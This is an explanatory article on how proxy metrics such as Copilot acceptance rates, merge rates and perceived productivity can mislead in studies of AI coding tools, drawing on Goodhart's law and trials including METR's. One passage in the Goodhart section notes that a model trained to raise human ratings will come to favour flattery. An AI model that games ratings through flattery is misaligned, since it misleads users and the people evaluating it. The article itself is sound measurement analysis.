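# Proxy metrics in studies of AI productivity and quality

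## What is a proxy metric, and why can it mislead?

GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. When the programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion, the software logs the acceptance as telemetry, the usage records that a tool collects automatically. A dashboard then shows administrators at the programmer's company the acceptance rate, which is the share of suggestions shown to programmers that they accepted. GitHub tells administrators in its guide to the dashboard that a rising rate "suggests increasing trust and usefulness". A manager who has to justify the subscription can easily go further and read it as rising productivity.

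The company bought the tool to get working software sooner or more cheaply. The acceptance rate is a proxy metric, a quantity that people measure in place of an outcome that is slower, more expensive or harder to observe. The outcome is the result that the study or decision is about, such as software in use, lasting skill or absence of harm. Every measure also has a time horizon, the time between the use of the AI and the measurement. For an accepted suggestion this is about a second, but it may be a year before a colleague has to change the accepted line and finds out whether it was good.

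The same metric can be a proxy in one study and the outcome in another. An engineer who wants to know whether suggestions irritate programmers can treat the acceptance rate as an almost direct measure of that.

Research on AI coding assistants depends heavily on proxies. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 studies and counted 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it, with a typical study using about five. They class all of these as proxies except developers' direct assessments of their own productivity. Those assessments are arguably proxies too, since they measure how productive developers felt.

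### From tool use to lasting effects

It helps to arrange the measures in the order in which the things they measure happen. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, do this with a program logic model, a diagram borrowed from people who evaluate social programmes. It runs from an organisation's resources through its activities to short-term outcomes, and then to the long-term goals that justified the expense. A similar chain fits AI assistance. Somebody uses the tool, the tool produces an immediate output, the output goes into a finished piece of work, and the work has lasting effects.

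| Stage | Programming | Writing | Learning | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Active users, requests per day | Active users, requests per day | Active users, requests per day | None |
| Immediate output | Acceptance rate, lines of code | Text-quality score | Assisted performance | Seconds to days |
| Finished work | Merged pull requests, releases | The report or letter as sent | The completed course | Days to months |
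| Lasting effects | Software in use, defects, cost of upkeep | What readers understand and do | Unassisted performance, retention and transfer | Weeks to years |

A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that others review before someone merges it into the project, and a release is a packaged version of the software that its makers offer to users. A text-quality score is a rating that human graders or a model give a piece of writing, usually without checking what the writing went on to achieve. Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while AI is available, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does such tasks after it is removed. Retention means keeping a skill after a delay, and transfer means applying it to new problems. The chain is similar for an AI system's safety, in that users approve of an answer at once, while any harm may appear much later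 and affect someone else.

Commercial dashboards report nothing below the third row. GitHub's *New Copilot usage metrics impact dashboard* (2026) gives administrators merged pull requests per user per month, the speed of merging and lines of code per day, broken down by how deeply people have adopted the tool. GitHub's *Copilot impact dashboard adds a return on investment section* (2026), published just over two weeks later, sets the monthly cost of Copilot per developer beside pull requests per month. The section is headed "Potential return on investment", although a return in the ordinary sense belongs in the bottom row. GitHub hedges by asking readers to treat the figures as "directional", a word it had already used for its counts of lines suggested, added and deleted in *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026).

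A measure further down the chain is usually better evidence because fewer later steps could fail, but some always remain. A programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it ten minutes later. A team may merge a change into a product that it never releases, or release a product that nobody installs. The merge itself is also ambiguous. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) notes that merge outcomes in its own data reflect how a project handles its changes and do not directly measure review effort or the quality of the change.

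### Construct validity

Productivity, skill and safety are what social scientists call constructs. They can't be measured directly, so a researcher has to measure something observable and assume how it relates to the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates this with income as a proxy for socioeconomic status. The simplest model assumes that status equals income and that recorded income equals true income. Either assumption can fail separately. The first fails for an artist with a fortune and a small salary. The second failed in the British benefits system, where software added up wages over a rolling month and sometimes counted two monthly pay cheques in the same period. A manager who ranks teams by merged pull requests likewise assumes that the number merged equals productivity and that the recorded number is correct, generally without stating either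 assumption.

Construct validity is the extent to which a number measures the thing that its name claims. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it comes in degrees, and they break it into several checks, which are easy to try on merged pull requests:

- Content validity asks whether the measure covers the whole construct. Merge counts leave out reviewing, design and helping colleagues.
- Convergent validity asks whether it agrees with other measures of the same construct. The other measures must already have proved themselves, or the agreement gives false comfort: merge counts may well agree with lines of code simply because both grow with volume.
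- Discriminant validity asks whether the number is picking up something else, such as a team's habit of cutting its work into small pieces.
- Predictive validity asks whether it forecasts anything outside its own formula, for example whether customers use the new feature.

Jacobs and Wallach say a measure has face validity if it looks plausible, which is necessary but counts for little alone. A measure should also be reliable, meaning that a second measurement should give a similar result to the first if the construct has not changed. They cite a New York teacher with 26 years of experience whom a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness" scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade text, treating the grade as a measurement of quality, the construct.

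Liu and colleagues call it a proxy-construct mismatch when a proxy captures its construct only imperfectly. Their main example comes from American health care, where an algorithm chose patients for extra help and its evaluators used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need for care. The algorithm looked well calibrated across racial groups when judged by cost. But Black patients typically incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs, because they had worse access to care, and when researchers measured health needs more directly they found large disparities in the algorithm's predictions. More data on costs would not have revealed these disparities. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives a similar example from hiring, where an employer who measures employees' quality by past salary builds existing pay gaps into the definition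 of quality.

A metric's formula can also change while its name stays the same. Microsoft's *Copilot Dashboard* shows managers a figure called "Copilot assisted hours". In June 2025 Microsoft changed the calculation and told customers that the values would go up, including those for earlier months, even though the time saved in those months had not changed.

### Four ways in which a proxy fails

A proxy most obviously misleads when it captures only part of the outcome. In *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding*, Greg Wilson (2026) gives the example of a programmer who replaces 2,000 lines of tangled logic with 200 clean ones. The software is better, but the line count falls by 1,800. He makes the same criticism of timing how fast people produce code with AI without counting the hours they or their colleagues spend reviewing and debugging it. This measure covers only the part of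 the work that AI speeds up, which is also the part that is easy to time.

A second kind of failure occurs when a new tool such as AI raises the metric without improving the outcome it is meant to track. A clear, well-organised essay used to be decent evidence that a student had thought the subject through, because there were few other ways to produce one. With a chatbot, a student can hand in such an essay after five minutes. This can happen even if the student isn't cheating and the teacher hasn't set a target. The teacher's long experience with essays doesn't prevent the mistake, because it all comes from a time when students usually had to think a subject through to write a good essay.

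A proxy can also mislead when people or models optimize it. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular form in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Wilson writes that developers who know their managers count commits (saved changes to the code) make more and smaller ones, and that developers split tickets when managers count those. A model doesn't need to know what is being measured. If its makers train it to raise human ratings, training will favour whatever raises them, including flattery.

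In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four of the mechanisms that "Goodhart's law" covers. They call the true goal G and the proxy M, and imagine someone who keeps only the cases where M exceeds a threshold.

- In the regressional variant M is simply G plus noise. Whoever selects for a high M also selects for lucky noise. If true quality and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a chatbot answer that graders put 10 points above average is on expectation only 5 points better than average. No inexact measure escapes this.
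- In the extremal variant the relation between M and G holds in the ordinary range and fails outside it. Longer answers may be more thorough up to a page or so, and at ten pages they are padding.
- In the causal variant the person in charge acts on the number and cuts its link to the goal. A team leader who orders that every change go in as two pull requests doubles the count and alters nothing else.
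- In the adversarial variant other people, with goals of their own, do the damage. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly legendary story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, whereupon people bred cobras. The developers who split their tickets belong here.

Honesty would stop people from splitting tickets, but it would not remove the random noise that raises some scores by luck. The popular wording of Goodhart's law is too strong if it means that making a measure a target always ruins it. In the regressional model, a higher measure M still goes with a higher expected value of the goal G, though the increase in G is smaller than it seems. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that the difference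 depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal. When very large discrepancies are not so rare, optimizing the measure can work against the goal.

A proxy metric can also mislead because of the people it compares or the period it covers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed one company's merged changes and checked how often developers reversed or repaired them soon afterwards. It found no sudden drop in quality but does not rule out a decline, because these rates are "short-horizon proxies that miss defects, incidents, and maintainability". GitHub's dashboard has an "adoption multiplier", which compares the output of engaged Copilot users with that of licence holders who hardly use it. GitHub warns that the two groups may differ in seniority or project difficulty, and advises against treating the multiplier as a standalone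 measure of productivity.

### Why a correlation is not enough

A small invented example shows that a proxy's correlation with the outcome, which is the usual argument for using it, guarantees little once AI provides another way to reach the same number.

Suppose each student practises without AI for E hours, scores P = 10E on the exercises, and gains L = 2E units of skill. The score is always five times the skill gained, so a researcher who checked the score as a proxy for skill at this stage would have good reason to trust it.

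With AI, each student works one hour less and gains 30 points from the assistant's help. The score becomes 10(E − 1) + 30, or 10E + 20, and the skill becomes 2(E − 1), or 2E − 2. So every student's score rises by 20 and their skill falls by 2. For example, a student who would have worked five hours now works four, and their score goes from 50 to 70 while their skill goes from 10 to 8.

Within the group that has AI, score and skill are still perfectly correlated, and each unit of skill still corresponds to five points. Only the constant has changed, from P = 5L to P = 5L + 30, and nobody can detect that by looking at either group alone. A researcher who applied the old rule to the 20 additional points would report a gain of 4 in skill. Combining the groups may not reveal the problem either. If each group has five students, whose hours without AI would be 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation between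 score and skill across all ten is about 0.58, which many people would take as support for the proxy.

The correlation means that, within each group, students who score higher also know more. The study's purpose was to find out whether giving students AI makes them know more, which requires measuring L at least once both with AI and without it. Statisticians call a short-run measure a surrogate when they use it to predict a treatment's effect on a long-run outcome. They have formal tests of when this is safe, and a high correlation alone is not enough to pass them.

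A better study design gives stronger evidence that AI changed a metric, but it doesn't fix a misleading metric. In a randomized trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as the twelve new engineers and the new cloud provider in Wilson's example. The trial therefore gives much better evidence that AI caused the change. But if the score were its only measure, even a perfectly run trial on the students above would correctly show a gain of 20 points and miss the lost skill.

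### Why people use proxies all the same

Outcomes take a long time to appear. A company that must renew its licences in the spring cannot wait two years to learn what the code costs to maintain, and by then its developers will probably be using a different model. Of the 45 studies that Wittig and colleagues reviewed, 34 collected data once and only six ran long term.

Outcomes are also noisy, especially when they are rare. Suppose one merged change in a hundred causes a serious fault, and AI raises this to 1.5 in a hundred. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a researcher needs roughly 7,700 independent changes in each group to detect the increase. Detecting the same proportional rise in an acceptance rate, from 30% to 45%, takes about 160 suggestions per group. A small firm can collect that many suggestions in an afternoon but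 may never merge 7,700 changes.

Measuring the real outcome can also be expensive. To measure lasting skill, researchers have to call people back weeks later and test them without the tool, and to measure maintainability, someone has to try to change the code. Liu and colleagues distinguish outcomes that nobody can observe, such as the true amount of crime, from those that people could measure if not for practical barriers, such as a patient's detailed health needs. Lasting skill and maintainability seem to belong mostly to the second group, so using a proxy for them is a choice about money and time, and researchers could measure them directly in a small sample.

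For some decisions, a proxy metric is enough. GitHub lists a faulty configuration among the possible causes of a sudden drop in the acceptance rate, and an administrator looking for a broken installation doesn't need to wait for the long-run outcome.

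## What does the acceptance rate of AI code suggestions measure?

If Copilot shows a programmer 200 suggestions and the programmer accepts 50, the acceptance rate is 25%. Companies differ in what they count as "shown" and "accepted".

### What counts as shown, accepted and kept

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler et al., 2022) describes how GitHub counted code suggestions in early 2022. The software recorded an "opportunity" whenever a suggestion might be appropriate, for example when the cursor was not in the middle of a word, and showed a suggestion at about one in seven opportunities. Over four weeks, the average developer in the sample saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504, or 27%. This rate pools all developers' suggestions, so heavy users count for more. When each developer's rate was calculated separately, the mean was 26% and the median was 24%.

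*AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024), a study of Meta's assistant CodeCompose, counted a suggestion as shown only if it stayed on the screen for at least 750 milliseconds, long enough for the developer to take it in. This rule is sensible, but it also removes from the denominator the suggestions that disappeared sooner because developers kept typing. If a tool displays 1,000 suggestions, developers accept 150, and 300 of the others disappear too quickly to count, the acceptance rate is 15% without the rule and 21% with it.

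Pressing Tab accepts the whole suggestion, whatever its length. Meta's CodeCompose normally offers one line at a time, so a developer who wants five lines presses Tab five times, whereas GitHub's Copilot may offer all five as a single suggestion. Meta's overall acceptance rate of 22% and GitHub's 27% therefore measure somewhat different things.

Developers may edit or delete a suggestion soon after accepting it. GitHub's software checked accepted suggestions after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes to see whether the text was unchanged or "mostly unchanged", meaning an edit distance of less than 33%. After ten minutes, 46% of the average developer's accepted suggestions were unchanged and 76% were at least mostly unchanged.

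### GitHub's 2022 study

Much of the acceptance rate's standing as a metric comes from a study by Ziegler and colleagues, who looked for the usage measure that best matched developers' own view of their productivity. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free technical preview who had agreed to receive messages, and matched 2,047 responses to usage records. Respondents rated their agreement with twelve statements, including "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot" and others about frustration, speed, learning and staying in the flow. The researchers averaged these ratings into one score and correlated it with each usage measure.

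| Usage measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted, per suggestion shown (the acceptance rate) | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, per suggestion shown | 0.23 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, per suggestion shown | 0.17 |
| Characters accepted, per active hour | 0.16 |
| Suggestions shown, per active hour | 0.11 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, per suggestion accepted | 0.00 |

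The acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the survey score, but at 0.24 it accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The share of shown suggestions that were still mostly intact half a minute later did almost as well. Persistence was a very poor predictor only when measured as a share of *accepted* suggestions. That measure leaves out how often the developer found anything worth accepting, so someone who accepts two suggestions a day and keeps both scores 100%.

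The result surprised Ziegler and colleagues, who had expected persistence to add something. Their explanation is that a suggestion can be useful as a template. A developer who accepts ten lines and rewrites six may have got further than one who accepts a single obvious line and keeps it, but the first case counts as a failure under a persistence measure. Another possible explanation is that a Tab press and a survey answer both record the same person's opinion of Copilot, so somebody who likes the tool will tend to score high on both.

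The acceptance rate predicted *perceived* productivity, which is itself a proxy. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention an earlier experiment in which developers liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster. The evaluation organisation METR has since tested the gap between perceived and actual productivity in trials. Even if perceived productivity correlates with actual productivity, the acceptance rate may not. With a correlation of 0.24 between acceptance and perceived productivity, and supposing one of 0.5 between perceived and actual productivity, the correlation between acceptance and actual productivity could be anywhere from −0.72 to 0.96.

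Ziegler and colleagues recommended acceptance rate for coarse monitoring and for comparing small changes to a model, but advised against using it as the only criterion of quality. They point out that a developer who accepts 80% of suggestions because of a faulty Tab key will probably not be extra productive.

### What else moves the rate

Some of the variation in acceptance rate has little to do with how good the tool is. At Meta, the rate ranged from 17% for Rust code to 22% for Python code. Among Copilot users in the United States, it was 21.2% in normal working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. Ziegler and colleagues found that the timing itself mattered very little. People who usually code at weekends accept a larger share of suggestions, while weekday programmers accept a smaller share than usual when they work on a Saturday.

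A later version of the study, *Measuring GitHub Copilot’s Impact on Productivity*, adds that junior developers accept more suggestions and also report larger gains. This does not explain away the original correlation, because acceptance and perceived productivity were still correlated within every experience group, at between about 0.14 and 0.27. But a company that hires twenty graduates may see its acceptance rate rise without any change in the software.

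The acceptance rate also depends on when suggestions appear. Murali and colleagues saw acceptance fall as suggestions took longer to arrive; developers were content to wait 300 to 500 milliseconds but not more than a second. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that programmers were three to ten times more likely to accept a suggestion if they had requested it with a keyboard shortcut. A vendor could therefore raise the rate considerably by showing suggestions only on request.

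The strongest evidence on personal habit comes from *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed logs of about 66,000 suggestions that an assistant made to 113 developers at a large technology company over six months. The developer's acceptance rate over the previous week and the equivalent rate for the project both distinguished accepted suggestions from rejected ones. The suggestion's length, its similarity to the code above it and the time of day made no substantial difference.

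Jiang and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict each decision before the developer saw the suggestion. It was right 97% of the time, but always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time, because these developers rejected roughly nine suggestions in ten. The network's accuracy when it predicted an acceptance is more informative. It was right in 86% of those cases, but in 49% without the information about developers' habits.

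The most useful feature was the version of the code editor, which the company said tracks the version of the model behind it. Developers accepted fewer suggestions in newer versions, which the company attributed to programming libraries having changed while the model's training data had not. So the rate responds to the tool, though the logs lack what probably matters most, the code the developer intended to write. But a manager who compares two teams' acceptance rates is largely comparing their members' habits. Comparing the same developers before and after a change of model avoids this problem, and randomly choosing which developers get the new model is better still.

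### How a higher rate can mean less help

Most assistants can estimate how likely a suggestion is to be right and hide the doubtful ones. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 suggestions to offer a team. It rates 200 as likely to be right, and the developers would accept half of these. It rates the other 800 as doubtful, and the developers would accept 15% of them. Also suppose that each accepted suggestion saves 30 seconds and that reading and dismissing a bad one takes two seconds.

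| | Show everything | Show only the confident ones |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 200 |
| Suggestions accepted | 220 | 100 |
| Acceptance rate | 22% | 50% |
| Time saved by acceptances | 110 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Time lost on rejections | 26 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Net saving | 84 minutes | 47 minutes |

Hiding the low-confidence suggestions more than doubles the acceptance rate but nearly halves the help developers get. They would lose even more if the high-confidence suggestions tended to be the obvious ones, which save only a few keystrokes.

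The conclusion reverses if each bad suggestion breaks the developer's concentration and wastes ten seconds. Showing everything then loses the team 20 minutes, while showing only the confident suggestions saves 33. The two approaches break even when a bad suggestion wastes a little over five seconds. Showing only the confident suggestions raises the acceptance rate from 22% to 50% however long the interruptions last, so a team can't use the rate to work out which approach saves more time.

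Jiang and colleagues propose their network as this kind of filter. Their accuracy figures imply that, on a test set of 13,248 suggestions, it would have raised the acceptance rate from about 10% to 86%. It would have hidden some 12,000 suggestions, including about 170 that developers had accepted. That may well be worthwhile, since it removes many interruptions, but the new rate would not reflect the loss of 14% of the suggestions developers had accepted.

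Ziegler and colleagues describe an even simpler way to inflate the acceptance rate, which is to cut each suggestion in half and offer the halves one after the other. Suppose developers accept 30 of 100 suggestions. After the change, they accept 30 of the 100 first halves, then all 30 of the second halves that follow. They have now accepted 60 of 130 suggestions, so the rate rises from 30% to 46%, but they have exactly the same code as before. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. A product team that tries many designs and keeps whichever has the highest acceptance rate could easily arrive at shorter suggestions without intending to inflate the rate.

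### Acceptance and measured performance

Mozannar and colleagues compared acceptance with their own measurements of performance. They gave 243 participants, four fifths of them students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, some with autocomplete and some with a chat assistant, and the assistants ran on models of different strength. The researchers assigned participants to these groups at random, except for a GPT-4o chat group that they added later. Participants without AI took 400 seconds per task on average.

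| Model | Autocomplete acceptance rate | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) | Time per task compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.2 | 10 seconds more |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | 64 seconds less |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | 78 seconds less |

The helpfulness ratings follow the acceptance rates, which fits GitHub's finding that acceptance reflects how useful people think the tool is. But higher acceptance rates did not go with shorter task times. Participants accepted the smallest share of suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and rated it the least helpful, yet with it they finished tasks about a minute sooner than people working alone. With the smaller CodeLlama-7b, they accepted nearly twice as large a share and saved no time. Comments afterwards suggest why they disliked the larger model. More than half complained that its autocomplete ignored the context, for instance by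 suggesting code in the wrong programming language.

This evidence is only suggestive. Each group had only about 25 to 35 people, and the times cover both autocomplete and chat, while the acceptance rates cover autocomplete alone. Only the time saved with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and the difference between 5% and 9% could also be due to chance. No group completed significantly more tasks than the people working without AI. All these models are very old, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to current tools. But the experiment undermines the assumption that people must work faster with whichever of two models has the higher acceptance rate.

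Persistence matched the task times better than acceptance rate did, since accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 stayed in the code more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it, and checking whether the code is still there a minute later detects these deletions. The apparent conflict with GitHub's study probably arises because Ziegler and colleagues compared their measures with how productive developers felt, while Mozannar and colleagues compared theirs with how long tasks took.

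Murali and colleagues at Meta call the acceptance rate of their tool, CodeCompose, a good measure of product usage, but write that whether developers are more productive "has to be measured explicitly". They also think the rate can understate the benefit, because developers get value from suggestions they rework. In their figures, a higher acceptance rate does not always mean that a tool contributes more of the code. Google had reported a higher acceptance rate than Meta (25% against 22%), but accepted suggestions made up only 3% of its new code, compared with 8% at Meta. Within Meta, developers accepted a smaller share of suggestions in Rust than in Python, but CodeCompose wrote a slightly larger share of their Rust (9%) than of their Python (8%).

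### What developers say that one or two numbers miss

*Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at the bank BNY Mellon about their satisfaction with Copilot and how much time it saved them, because acceptance rates, the preferred measure, were not reliably available for all engineers. Of the 2,989 responses, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. Satisfaction and reported time savings had a correlation of only 0.34. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied despite saving at most half an hour a week, while more than 100 saved over two hours and were neutral or unhappy. Acceptance rate alone is unlikely to be a good proxy for both satisfaction and time saved, since the two are only weakly correlated even when the same people report both in one survey.

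The researchers then interviewed 11 developers and managers, and drew out six things that the interviewees thought a measure of productivity should cover:

- whether developers can solve problems without asking colleagues or searching the web
- frustration and mental effort
- how fast and how well people complete tasks
- how easily colleagues can review the code
- whether developers build up technical expertise
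- whether they feel that the code is theirs

Acceptance is at best loosely related to the first three, and it can rise while the others get worse. One manager worried about newcomers who need to learn a technology, saying "if the code just works, then you just accept it". A high acceptance rate may mean that such a developer is learning little. Another interviewee said that people who wrote most of a program themselves know where to look when it breaks, so ownership is partly a matter of pride but also helps during a failure at the bank. The person who accepts a suggestion saves time, but a colleague may have to spend that time reviewing the code. Chen and colleagues note that neither acceptance nor commit frequency measures the hours spent on a task or its review.

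The interviews are more useful for deciding what to measure, because they covered only eleven people at one bank and cannot show how common or large these effects are.

### When an agent writes the whole pull request

Programmers now often hand an entire task to a coding agent, a program that reads the code, changes it, runs tests and opens a pull request. There are no inline suggestions to accept, so the nearest equivalent to the acceptance rate is the merge rate, the share of the agent's pull requests that get merged. Merging happens later in development than accepting a suggestion, and the decision covers a complete change, so one would expect the merge rate to be the better measure.

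The main source of data is AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) used it to compare five agents with human developers in popular open-source projects up to June 2025. The projects had merged 77% of the human pull requests, 65% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 49% of Devin's and 38% of those from Copilot's agent. These were early products, some only weeks old, so the figures don't show what agents can do today, but they illustrate well how the metric behaves.

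The merge rate of pull requests has the same problem with its denominator. When the data ended, projects had merged 38% of Copilot's pull requests and rejected 32%, leaving 30% undecided, while almost all of Devin's had been decided. Copilot's merge rate is therefore lower than Devin's when all pull requests are counted, but higher, at 54% to 50%, when only the decided ones are.

The mix of tasks affects acceptance, much as programming language does. Projects merged 89% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 77% of humans'. Documentation also made up 21% of Codex's pull requests but only 8% of the human ones. Easier work can therefore raise an agent's overall merge rate.

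A merge also doesn't always mean that somebody examined the code. Li and colleagues found no explicit review on 58% of the agents' pull requests, though the share was even higher for humans, at 75%. The typical successful Codex pull request was merged within 18 minutes of opening, compared with nearly four hours for a human one. This may reflect small, clearly correct changes or hasty approval, and the timestamps can't distinguish them. The acceptance rate can also understate the quality of agents' code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research in which only 36% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Others weren't merged because, for example, somebody had already solved the problem.

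The AIDev dataset contained 932,791 pull requests by August 2025. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) lists as an open question which of them reach production and stay there without a reversal or an urgent repair. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues answered part of this question by checking whether later pull requests repaired merged ones within 30 days. In the period with data on both agents and humans, 3.7% of the agents' merged pull requests needed such a repair, compared with 2.3% of the humans'. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The comparison does not adjust for the type of task, and a month is too short to reveal many security flaws or maintenance problems. Still, merged pull requests from these agents were not quite equivalent to those from people, although a merge rate counts them the same.

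Automatic counts of later bug fixes can overstate how often merged code needed repair. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first used a rule that flagged any later bug fix touching one of the same files, and it flagged 22.9% of the agents' merges. Human annotators then labeled a sample of the pairs of merges and later fixes, and a language model judged the rest. Only 4.5% of the agents' merges had a later change that repaired the original one.

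## Do developers who feel faster finish sooner?

GitHub argued for using the acceptance rate because it correlated with how productive developers felt. That correlation helps a manager only if developers can tell whether AI is speeding them up. In a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025, developers misjudged this.

### METR's early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip for each task decided whether the developer could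 use generative AI. If so, they could use any AI tool or none. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were near the frontier at the time.

The developers defined their tasks before random assignment, so AI could not change what counted as a task. METR paid them $150 an hour, so nobody earned more by rushing or splitting up the work. Developers recorded the time they spent on each task, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

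They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differ by more, 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts. The researchers adjusted for this by fitting

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

where T is the time a task took, F is the forecast time without AI, and AI is 1 or 0. The estimated change in time is e^β − 1, which came to 0.19.

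Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the developers believed it had taken 80. Outside experts' forecasts were no more accurate. Economists predicted a 39% saving, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The 19% slowdown is based on times that the developers recorded, which were reasonably accurate. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% according to the recordings and 24% according to the developers' own times. The developers were also fairly good at judging which tasks would be long, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. They misjudged how long the same task would have taken without AI, which nobody observes.

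The researchers labeled the screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, and somewhat more time doing nothing visible. They accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and did the work by hand.

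Still, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. Some said the work took less effort with AI, though others noticed no difference. A developer who reads Twitter while waiting for a long edit may work slowly but feel less tired, and could easily mistake feeling less tired for being faster.

The slowdown held up under most of the researchers' checks, but the study covered 16 developers using tools that are now very old. METR estimates that a quarter of them were faster with AI. Becker and colleagues found no sign that practice helped over the first 50 hours with Cursor. One developer with more experience than that seemed about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had already had over 100 hours of experience during the study, and adding that developer's tasks brought the estimated speedup for the experienced group to roughly zero.

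### The trials that found a speedup

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelancers in 2022 to write a small HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. Half had Copilot, and everyone earned more for finishing sooner. Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. For *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues asked each of 96 Google engineers to add the same logging service to code they had not seen before. The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without took 114. After adjusting for seniority and other factors, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%, but the adjusted estimate was no longer statistically significant.

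Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analyzed experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer that randomly assigned who got access to Copilot first. They counted pull requests instead of timing tasks. Many developers ignored the offer (at Microsoft only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks), so the researchers scaled up the difference between the groups, which also scaled up the noise. If, say, an offer raises a group's output by 5% and its share of users by 20 percentage points, the users it brought in must have gained 25%.

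| Trial | Task | Measure | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One small program, from scratch | Time until all tests passed | 56% less time (21% to 89% less) |
| Paradis and colleagues | One set task in unfamiliar code | Time in the editor and related tools | 21% less time (40% less to 3% more) |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work at three companies | Pull requests per week | 26% more (about 6% to 46% more) |
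| Becker and colleagues | Developers' own tasks in familiar code | Time per task, including review | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The Google and METR intervals overlap slightly. Cui and colleagues estimated increases of 27%, 18% and 54% at the three companies, but only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Another experiment at Accenture, abandoned after layoffs, gave an estimate of 39% fewer pull requests, with a very wide margin of error. Including it lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

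The tasks also differed. An HTTP server is a textbook exercise, and models had probably seen many during training. The freelancers were finished when their code passed twelve tests that they could read in advance, whereas METR's developers had to meet the standards of a mature project, which often include documentation, further tests and a particular style. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of such a task right without meeting these other requirements. Measuring only the time until the tests pass would therefore leave out much of the work that AI did badly.

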